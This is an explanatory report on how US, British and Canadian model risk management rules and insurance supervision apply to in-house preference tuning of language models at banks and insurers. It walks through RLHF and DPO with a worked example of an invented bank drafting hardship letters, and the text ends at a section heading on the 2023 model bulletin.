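# Model risk management rules and in-house preference tuning of language models at banks and insurers

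## How preference tuning works and what model risk management asks

Model risk management (MRM) is the set of policies and checks that a bank or insurer uses to limit the harm from models that are wrong or misused. These models usually produce numbers, such as credit scores, valuations of securities and forecasts of trading losses. Preference tuning trains a language model further to make it more likely to give replies that raters prefer or that score well under a written rule. MRM becomes relevant to preference tuning when a financial firm tunes an open-weight base model, meaning a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and train further, on the firm's own judgements about which replies are better. Someone in the firm then has to decide whether the tuned model is fit for use.

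The example used throughout is invented, including its figures. A bank receives complaints and hardship requests (letters from customers who can no longer keep up their repayments and want relief). It collects 5,000 preference pairs, each made up of two replies to one letter and a label for the better reply. It tunes an open model on these pairs and has the tuned model draft 200,000 replies a year, or forty for each labelled pair.

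### From base model to preference pairs

A base model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama model further, answered the same prompt in two plain sentences.

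Supervised fine-tuning is the first step. Developers collect prompts and replies worth imitating, then train the model to predict each reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples. The invented bank could use old letters that its complaints team considers good. It could also avoid much of the work by starting with an open model, since publishers often release a version that has already been through this stage. Either way, the model learns to imitate the examples, but it isn't taught what to avoid or which of two decent letters is better.

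To get that information, firms usually start with a reward rubric, which is a written set of criteria, weights and absolute limits that people or programs use to judge replies. The bank's rubric might require that a draft acknowledge the customer's difficulty and never promise relief that the bank has not granted.

Once it has a rubric, the bank produces preference pairs. It gives the model a customer's letter, samples two draft replies and asks a rater to choose the better one. For example, a customer might write that she has lost her job and cannot make the March payment. Draft A sets out three forms of relief and asks for proof of income. Draft B is half as long and friendlier, but leaves out the form of relief that costs the bank most. The pair and the rater's choice then go into the data set.

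Developers prefer to collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But Lambert stresses that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Raters often use a five-point or eight-point scale to record how strongly they prefer a reply, but developers commonly reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of that information.

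The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare replies against a rubric. It can label thousands of pairs overnight, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how developers convert rubric scores into preference labels. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and machine labels is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while machine labels are consistent but repeat their biases across the whole data set. For a bank, repeated bias is arguably the worse problem, because a consistent error in 5,000 pairs looks like an intended policy.

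### Turning preferences into a reward

To learn from pairs, developers need a formula that links a choice between two replies to some underlying quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the customer's letter), $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies, and $r(x,y)$ is a score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reply scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, to about 95%.

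The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding any amount to every score for a given prompt, and a different amount for the next prompt, leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So a score of 4.2 on a hardship letter and 4.2 on a complaint about a fee don't necessarily mean the same thing, and neither score is evidence that the letter is acceptable. A risk officer who wants to use the score as a pass mark would first have to calibrate it against something else.

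The classic route fits the scores explicitly. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its text output with a single number, and train this reward model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) reply, $y_l$ the rejected (losing) one, $D$ the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over that set. The loss is small when the reward model puts the chosen reply well ahead. Then comes reinforcement learning, a loop in which the language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more frequent. The quantity to maximise is

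$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began. $D$ now supplies only prompts, because the model generates the replies itself. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over replies that the model in training generates. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference but leaves it less room to increase reward.

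The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited set of replies and is reliable only for similar ones. If the tuned model moves far enough from them, it will produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure called over-optimisation. The method also takes a lot of data and computing. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts with compared replies to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning, and even the simplest set-up uses three large models at once.

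### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each reply and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

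$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can readily compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible reply. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one reply from that of another reply to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. Put the expression into the reward model's loss and the reward model vanishes:

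$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)-\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio of a reply, which measures how much more or less probable the reply has become since training began. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes.

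In one example pair, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio has reached +2 for the chosen draft and −1 for the rejected one. The model gives the chosen draft about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected draft about 0.37 times. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The logistic function turns 0.3 into about 0.574, and the negative natural logarithm of that is about 0.554, which is the loss for this pair. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was 0.693.

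The update then changes the parameters so that the chosen draft becomes more probable and the rejected one less so. Each pair's weight in the update depends on how wrong the model still is about that pair. For this pair the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.426. It would be 0.574 if the model had ranked the drafts the other way round by the same margin, and it is close to zero for a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin. This rule is sensible when the labels are right, but if a rater clicks the wrong button, the mislabelled pair gets more weight than similar pairs with correct labels.

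The loss can also fall while the chosen draft becomes less probable than it was before training. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen draft and −4 for the rejected one, for example, also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. Lambert describes this as one of DPO's core issues, in which the probabilities of both replies drop, the rejected one's further, and says researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text that appears nowhere in the data. How much this matters in practice is not well known. Still, a falling loss is weak evidence about the letters a tuned model will write, so somebody has to read a sample of them.

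Lambert still thinks most newcomers should start with DPO. Several controlled comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but DPO is cheaper and simpler, and the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, a reviewer at the invented bank should spend more time on the 5,000 pairs than on the training code.

### Rewards that a program can check

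Some tasks do not need preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a short program replaces the reward model and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the problem is to sum all primes below 20, the program checks whether the answer is 77. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against tests. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, whereas verifiable rewards are reliable but require an outcome that a machine can check.

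Some finance tasks have answers that can be checked. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025), in *FinDPO*, tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They used DPO, but their pairs came from an answer key. The chosen reply was the label already in the data set, and the rejected reply was a wrong label, preferably one the model had just produced. Training took four and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so cost is not a major barrier to this kind of work. The answer key is still worth checking, because 16,200 of the 32,970 labelled items, about half, came from a collection labelled by a GPT model.

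A program can check only part of a reply to a complaint. It can confirm that the draft quotes the right account number, states the correct fee and includes the deadline for taking the matter further, but it cannot confirm that the letter treats the customer fairly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* finds rubrics most compelling for criteria like fairness, which nothing outside the reply can decide. The bank could use code to check the facts and a rubric to score the rest, but it would still have to choose how much weight to give a correct deadline relative to a humane tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that being able to verify an outcome does not by itself settle what to reward or by how much.

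### The parts of model risk management

US banking takes most of its MRM vocabulary from SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued its successor, SR 26-2, which has the same title and keeps most of the ideas but excludes generative AI from its scope. The ideas are still worth learning because they show what careful checking of a model looks like in a bank.

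Both texts define a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A model can do harm either because it contains errors or because it is sound but used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Development therefore begins with a clear statement of purpose. For the invented bank, "drafts replies to complaints and hardship requests" is one purpose, and "decides who gets relief" would be another. If staff begin to treat the model's drafts as decisions, they have changed its use, and sound practice under SR 26-2 is to analyse the new use and review the controls around it.

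Model development includes choosing data and methods and running the developers' own tests. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to test models with extreme inputs and scenarios outside ordinary expectations, and to identify, justify and document any data used as a proxy for what they want to measure. Preference labels are clearly such a proxy, because they record which draft a rater liked, while the bank wants to know whether it is treating customers well.

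Validation means checking whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. SR 11-7 divides it into three elements. The first is a review of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design and assumptions and the evidence behind them. The second is ongoing monitoring once the model is in use, which includes comparing it with alternative models and tracking overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or change its output. The third is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. At the invented bank, a staff member who rewrites a draft has overridden the model, and frequent rewriting would suggest that the model needs work.

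Banks have to document all of this. They keep an inventory of their models, which under the 2011 guidelines lists each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions on use, responsible people and validation dates. Each variation that warrants its own validation gets a separate entry, so a bank that retunes its complaints model every quarter could soon have several entries for it.

The business unit that uses a model owns it and answers for its performance, and developers build it. Separate risk staff arrange an independent validation and can restrict the model's use. Internal audit then examines whether the whole system works, without repeating the validation. The principle common to these roles is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them, and the standing to get the model changed. SR 26-2 retains all three conditions.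 How much challenge a model receives depends on its materiality, which SR 26-2 bases on the model's purpose and on how far business decisions depend on its output.

### Why a credit score is easier to check

Outcomes analysis shows most clearly how a tuned language model is different. If a credit-scoring model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default within a year, about 300 should default. If defaults were independent of one another, the count would fall between roughly 267 and 333 in 95 years out of 100. A count of 420 would mean that either the model has a problem or the economy has changed in a way the model did not account for, and validators know they must find out which. They can also check whether the borrowers with the worst scores defaulted most often, and compare the scores with a credit bureau's. The Federal Reserve and OCC use the term "back-testing" for comparing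 forecasts with actual outcomes over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

The test is imperfect because a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and a model of long-term loans may need years of data. Still, whether a borrower defaulted is a matter of fact that the people who built the model do not decide.

No later event shows clearly whether a complaint reply was good. The bank can count how many customers write again, go to an ombudsman, or keep to a repayment plan. These figures are useful but ambiguous, since a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. The bank also can't see what would have happened if it had sent the other draft. The most convenient test is to hold back some preference pairs from training and measure how often the tuned model's choices match the raters'. This tests whether training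 succeeded, but it can't show that the raters were right, because their judgement is used for both training and testing.

### Where value judgements enter

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC observed that subjective choices arise at every stage of modelling, from development to validation, and concluded that this makes sound risk management more important. Preference tuning involves a different kind of judgement. A bank can eventually test its choice of variables for a credit score against actual defaults, but no later outcome will settle several of the choices at the invented bank.

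| Step | What people at the invented bank must decide |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether a model should draft replies to people in financial distress at all |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Which old letters deserve imitation, given that they reflect old policies |
| Reward rubric | How to weigh completeness, warmth, brevity and cost to the bank, and which limits are absolute |
| Choice of raters | Whose idea of "better" counts: complaints staff, lawyers, customers or an LLM judge |
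| Preference pairs | Which of two acceptable drafts wins, and what to do when raters disagree |
| Setting of $\beta$ | How far the raters' preferences may pull the model away from its starting point |
| Release | How many bad letters are tolerable; a rate of 0.5% means 1,000 a year |

Some of these decisions are easy to inspect. A validator can read the rubric and object to it, and can vary $\beta$ and test the results, even though that setting looks like a technical detail. The labels are harder to challenge. In the example of the customer who lost her job, suppose the rater chose draft B, the short and friendly letter that left out the expensive form of relief. The data set records only the two drafts and which one the rater chose. The rater may have liked the brevity, liked the tone, or thought it wise not to mention the costly option, but training will make all three features more likely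 in the next letter. Unless the bank also records the rater's reason, a validator who later reads that pair cannot tell whether the choice was a preference about style or a decision about which customers learn of their options.

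## Which bank rules apply to a tuned language model

Since April 2026, US guidance on model risk has excluded generative AI, so a bank that never records its raters' reasons does not breach it. Consumer credit and safe banking laws still apply to every letter the bank sends, and examiners have begun to ask about AI during routine visits. The hypothetical bank therefore has little official guidance on how to check its tuned model, but it can still be held accountable under those laws if the letters are bad.

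### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The letter that introduced SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's own copy of the 2011 guidance, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

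| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to do the same. Simple arithmetic and rule-based software don't count |
| Materiality | A reason for simpler practice at banks that rely little on models | Purpose and exposure together. For immaterial models, identification and monitoring may be enough |
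| Validation before first use | Expected. If data are lacking, the bank documents the gap and adds other controls | The general practice, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first, under limits or closer monitoring |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | No fixed interval |
| Size of bank | No asset threshold | Most relevant above $30 billion in total assets |
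| Non-compliance | No statement | Does not bring supervisory criticism in itself |
| Generative AI | No mention | Out of scope |

Both the SR 11-7 definition of a model and the narrower 2026 one refer to "quantitative estimates". For a language model, that shared phrase matters more than the narrowing, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell puts first in its list of changes. SR 11-7 allowed inputs based on judgement, but only where the output was a quantity, and a letter to a customer isn't an estimate. A language model does compute a probability for every possible next token and sample the letter from those probabilities, so one could argue that its output is quantitative, but the bank uses the letter and never looks at the probabilities. A strict reader could therefore have kept a letter-drafting model outside SR 11-7 too, so the 2026 exclusion settled an open question more than it exempted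 a model that had clearly been covered.

Even if the tuned model were in scope, a bank could faithfully apply the new account of materiality in SR 26-2 and still rate the model as immaterial. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. They measure exposure by how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, for instance by the size of the portfolio it affects, and they rate models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as generally riskier than others. A tool that drafts letters would score low on all of this. If a letter fails to mention a form of relief, the customer bears most of the loss, and the bank counts that loss only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a bad debt for the bank.

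The $30 billion threshold is not a strict cutoff for banks above or below it. Smaller banks with many models, complex models or unusual activities may still find the guidance relevant, and the OCC describes it as applicable to all community banks within those limits. The tuned model is out of scope at a bank of any size, so the threshold does not affect it.

The agencies base their promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance on their own 2021 regulations on the role of guidance, which already told examiners not to treat guidance as binding. In practice, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a website for compliance staff, examiners used SR 11-7 as a checklist and issued Matters Requiring Attention, which are formal findings that a bank has to fix, over gaps such as missing records of independent validation. A template site is a weak source for how examiners behaved across the industry,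 but the agencies would have had little reason to repeat the point so prominently if banks had always felt free to depart from the text. Poor management of model risk can still lead to supervisory action if it results in a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

### Footnote 3

In a four-sentence footnote, the agencies put generative and agentic AI models (agentic ones take actions as well as produce output) out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies don't suggest that the risk is low, and they don't define "generative" or "agentic".

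The third sentence is the one a bank has to act on. For any tool, process or system outside the guidance, the bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". This applies to spreadsheets as well as language models. The bank decides what is appropriate, and the sentence does not mention validation, an inventory or independent review. The last sentence confirms that the principles apply to traditional models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

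Preference tuning doesn't change the status of the invented bank's model. The model writes text both before and after tuning, so it is generative on any ordinary reading. The bank's internal policy governs it, and a small drafting choice there can have large effects. If the policy defines a model to include any AI system, the tuned model gets an inventory entry and a validator. If somebody later pastes the definition from SR 26-2 into the policy, the tuned model may drop out of the inventory without anyone deciding that it should. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out such matters themselves, which is a fair description given the text of the footnote.

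In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks the public for views and imposes no new rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The request was still only a plan on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). News coverage of the OCC's next step on AI, in November, does not mention the request. The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December 2026, though the lack of coverage does not prove this.

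### Whether a reward model is in scope when the tuned model is not

Classic preference tuning produces two models, and footnote 3 may apply to them differently. The argument below is an inference from the wording of SR 26-2, not a position the agencies have stated.

A reward model seems to meet each part of the definition of a model as a complex quantitative method that applies a statistical theory to turn input data into a quantitative estimate. It is complex, it returns a number, and it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which is a statistical theory of how people choose between two things. It also doesn't generate anything, because its developers removed the part that produces text. It would therefore be a non-generative AI model, and the principles would apply to it but not to the language model trained against it.

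Three things weaken this reading. The reward model usually begins as a copy of a generative model and shares nearly all of its parameters, so a bank could reasonably call it a component of a generative system. Its scores are also meaningful only when two drafts of the same letter are compared, so the model really estimates the chance that a rater would prefer one draft to the other. Finally, nobody at the bank bases a business decision on the score. Developers use the reward model only during training, so its exposure, as SR 26-2 uses the term, is close to zero.

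This last objection fails if the bank keeps the reward model in service. Suppose the model scores every new draft, and the bank sends any draft below some threshold to a senior member of staff. The score now determines which of 200,000 letters a year get a second look, and the model is hard to distinguish from the classifiers that banks already validate. The case for treating it as in scope is fairly strong, whereas the case is arguable at best for a reward model that exists only during training.

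The inference also depends on how the bank chooses to train.

| How the bank scores replies | Likely position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Arguably in scope, more clearly so if it also screens live drafts |
| LLM judge that returns a score | Probably out of scope, because the judge is a generative model even when its output is a number |
| Direct preference optimisation | No separate reward model exists to be in scope |
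| Program that checks the account number and fee | Out of scope as rule-based software |

The same 5,000 pairs, with the same judgements about which customers learn of their options, could go through any of the first three. A bank could avoid the question of whether a reward model is in scope by choosing direct preference optimisation, which many developers would pick anyway because it is cheaper. That is a good reason not to let scope decide what gets checked. Listing a reward model in the inventory takes little effort, and the pairs deserve the same scrutiny whether or not they are used to train one.

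### Laws that apply to the letters

The OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to see how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or detect a breach, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

For a bank that answers complaints and hardship requests, the most direct obligations come from consumer protection law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive acts in consumer finance. Draft B, the friendly letter that leaves out the form of relief that costs the bank most, may well be deceptive if a reasonable customer would think it lists every option, even if the omission came from a rater's preference for short letters. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age in any aspect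 of a credit transaction. If a tuned model wrote fuller letters to customers who used one style of English than to those who used another, a fair lending lawyer would have reason to look closely.

Both statutes matter to the people who validate the model, although neither specifies how to validate one, because they set legal limits on some choices in the reward rubric that would otherwise be matters of preference. For example, the bank can decide how to weigh brevity against warmth, but it can't rank brevity above telling the customer something the law requires it to disclose.

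Safety and soundness law is broader and, for this model, probably weaker. The exception in SR 26-2 preserves this law, which lets supervisors act against practices that endanger a bank. On 27 August, the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, on what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice and when examiners may issue Matters Requiring Attention. The agencies' October 2025 proposal tied both the definition and the Matters Requiring Attention to material harm to a bank's financial condition. A thousand bad hardship letters would rarely meet such a test, since they hurt customers far more than the bank's capital. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticism, arguing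 that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

The agencies also address third-party risk through guidance, issued jointly in June 2023. It covers a bank's dealings with outside firms, so it is relevant if the invented bank buys labels from a contractor or rents an LLM judge. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's discussion of vendor models, a bank still bears the risk of work it outsources.

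### What examiners do in practice

Examiners did not wait for a rule before asking about AI. On 12 June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that banking regulators had started raising the subject in routine examinations. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment. By October, six people had told Reuters that regulators were stepping up their efforts, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

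The OCC had explained part of its concern in a risk report in the spring. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the agency expected that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", and it listed validation among the problems for which the industry was still developing methods. OCC examiners who ask how a bank validated a tuned model are therefore asking about methods that their own agency considers unsettled.

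The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group for state supervisors, followed in September with optional examination material. It includes questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The material could affect more banks than SR 26-2 because state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them well below $30 billion in assets.

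On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title follows an executive order of that autumn, and "super intelligence" here means what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, including modest systems. The OCC (2026) divides models in a footnote to the framework just as SR 26-2 does. The April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is mainly for those that are, so there is now a document that addresses tuned language models at national banks.

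Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the text sets no expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observes that banks usually follow such documents closely even though they aren't binding. Banks have good reason to do so, since their examiners will be reading the same documents.

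Much of the framework resembles SR 11-7. Under the framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, a bank would document what a system is for, what it is not for, what data it may use and when a person must step in, both before deployment and after any material change. Certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with their scope, frequency and independence adapted to how much harm the system could do, how fast it changes and its potential to produce different outputs from the same input. Data governance may extend to new data that a bank creates through feedback, and preference pairs fit that description. Monitoring may address rare failures as well as average performance. The OCC has therefore restored a fair part of what footnote 3 left out, in the form of suggestions for examiners.

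The framework helps less in deciding how risky the invented bank's model is. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency they transfer to the system and how closely people oversee it. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The complaints model also drafts, but its drafts go outside the bank. Meghji, who writes about banking technology, proposes three tiers in which drafting tools rank low and anything that directly affects customer outcomes ranks high, and the complaints model fits both descriptions.

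Which description is right depends mostly on the staff who review the drafts. The OCC uses "human-in-the-loop" for review and approval before a bank uses an output, and "human-on-the-loop" for active monitoring by someone able to intervene. At 200,000 replies a year, or about 800 each working day, five minutes of real review per draft would take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Two people could spend one minute on each draft, but they would be unlikely to notice when a draft omits a form of relief. A bank that justifies the low tier by citing human review should be able to show an examiner which level of staffing it has.

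Banks that want a longer list of controls can use the Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Treasury issued it in February 2026 along with a lexicon, the first two of six planned resources on AI, according to Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026). stayblog's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup* counts 230 control objectives in the framework. A control objective states a result that a firm's controls should achieve and leaves the firm to choose the means. The framework is not a regulation. It is useful to the invented bank because it was written for AI in finance and has no exclusion like the one in footnote 3. But 230 objectives is a lot for one model that writes letters, and a small bank would have to decide which of them to ignore.

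### Whether to keep SR 11-7's principles anyway

The 2011 guidance has been replaced, and the new guidance does not cover generative models. A bank can still choose to put its tuned model through the old process, but people who write about bank supervision disagree about whether it should.

Meghji thinks SR 11-7 already gives banks a working framework for AI, and that they are wrong to treat AI as a new category that needs a new one. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that general risk management expectations still apply and that auditors will keep tracing where a bank's data come from and where they go. It argues that the agencies left generative AI out because no fixed framework could keep pace with it, so banks should expect more guidance and prepare for it. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template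 for regulating AI* that examiners have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

The main argument for banks to stop applying SR 11-7 to language models is that the 2011 guidance has been rescinded. RiskTemplate points out that internal policies citing it as their authority are now out of date, and regards the move away from prescriptive practice as the biggest change. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Voluntarily keeping the old standards also carries a practical risk. If a bank commits in its policy to meeting SR 11-7's standards for every generative model and then fails to do so, an auditor or a plaintiff could find a documented breach of the bank's own rules.

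Congress could settle which rules apply. Federal agencies put agentic AI outside their guidance, but state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. A bank that dismantles its model risk management process now might have to rebuild it.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because SR 26-2 kept most of the principles. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, from the consultancy Management Solutions, finds that the core architecture survived, including all three parts of validation. SR 26-2 mainly removed detail, such as the yearly review of each model. That detail suits the invented bank badly anyway, because a yearly review is too infrequent for a model retuned every quarter, and a template built around back-testing doesn't cover whether raters preferred the right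 letters. The sensible course is probably to keep effective challenge, a written purpose and a record of limitations, and to drop the parts of the old procedure that assume a numerical forecast. The critics of SR 11-7 have a good argument against its paperwork, but they haven't offered one against having somebody independent read the preference pairs.

### Britain and Canada

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, and the divergence is plain in how regulators define a model's output.

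Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks for safety and soundness, published its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023. It took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, except that the output may be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a language model that drafts letters can count. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and the PRA considers that AI can make a model more complex and therefore in need of more scrutiny. The PRA also expects each firm to make a named senior manager accountable for model risk management.

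SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms incorporated in the UK that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with internal models. Whether the PRA's principles cover a British bank's letter-writing model therefore depends on how the bank calculates its capital, even though the model plays no part in that calculation. A lender that uses the standard formulas could tune the same model on the same preference pairs and would not be covered.

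Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has issued the broadest guideline. The final version of Guideline E-23, published on 11 September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model names AI and machine learning methods and refers to processing input data "to generate results". That wording covers the tuned model, the reward model and the LLM judge, so the argument over footnote 3 is unnecessary in Canada. But OSFI asks institutions to match their effort to the risk of each model.

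A bank operating in the United States, Britain and Canada could have one tuned model that is out of scope in New York, in scope in London if its British subsidiary has the capital permission, and in scope in Toronto from May 2027. Such a bank will need a way to validate generative models whatever the US agencies decide, and may find it simpler to use the same process in the United States.

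## What insurance supervisors ask about a tuned model

Unlike the bank agencies, US insurance supervisors explicitly cover generative models in their main document on AI, and in 2026 twelve states tried out a questionnaire with a column for counting them. An insurer with a tuned model can therefore expect more questions than a bank, though few are about the preferences the model has learned.

States, rather than the federal government, supervise most US insurance. Their chief insurance regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts laws and bulletins that each state may adopt, change or ignore.

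The insurer in this section is invented, like the bank. It sells home insurance, tunes an open-weight base model on 5,000 preference pairs, and uses the tuned model to draft 200,000 letters a year to claimants. The adjuster who decides the claim approves each letter. Suppose the insurer will pay for a burst pipe but not for the rotten floor beneath it, and raters compare two drafts of the letter. Draft A quotes the exclusion, lists evidence that could change the decision, and explains how to ask for a review. The raters tend to pick draft B, which is shorter and kinder but doesn't mention the review.

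### The 2023 model bulletin

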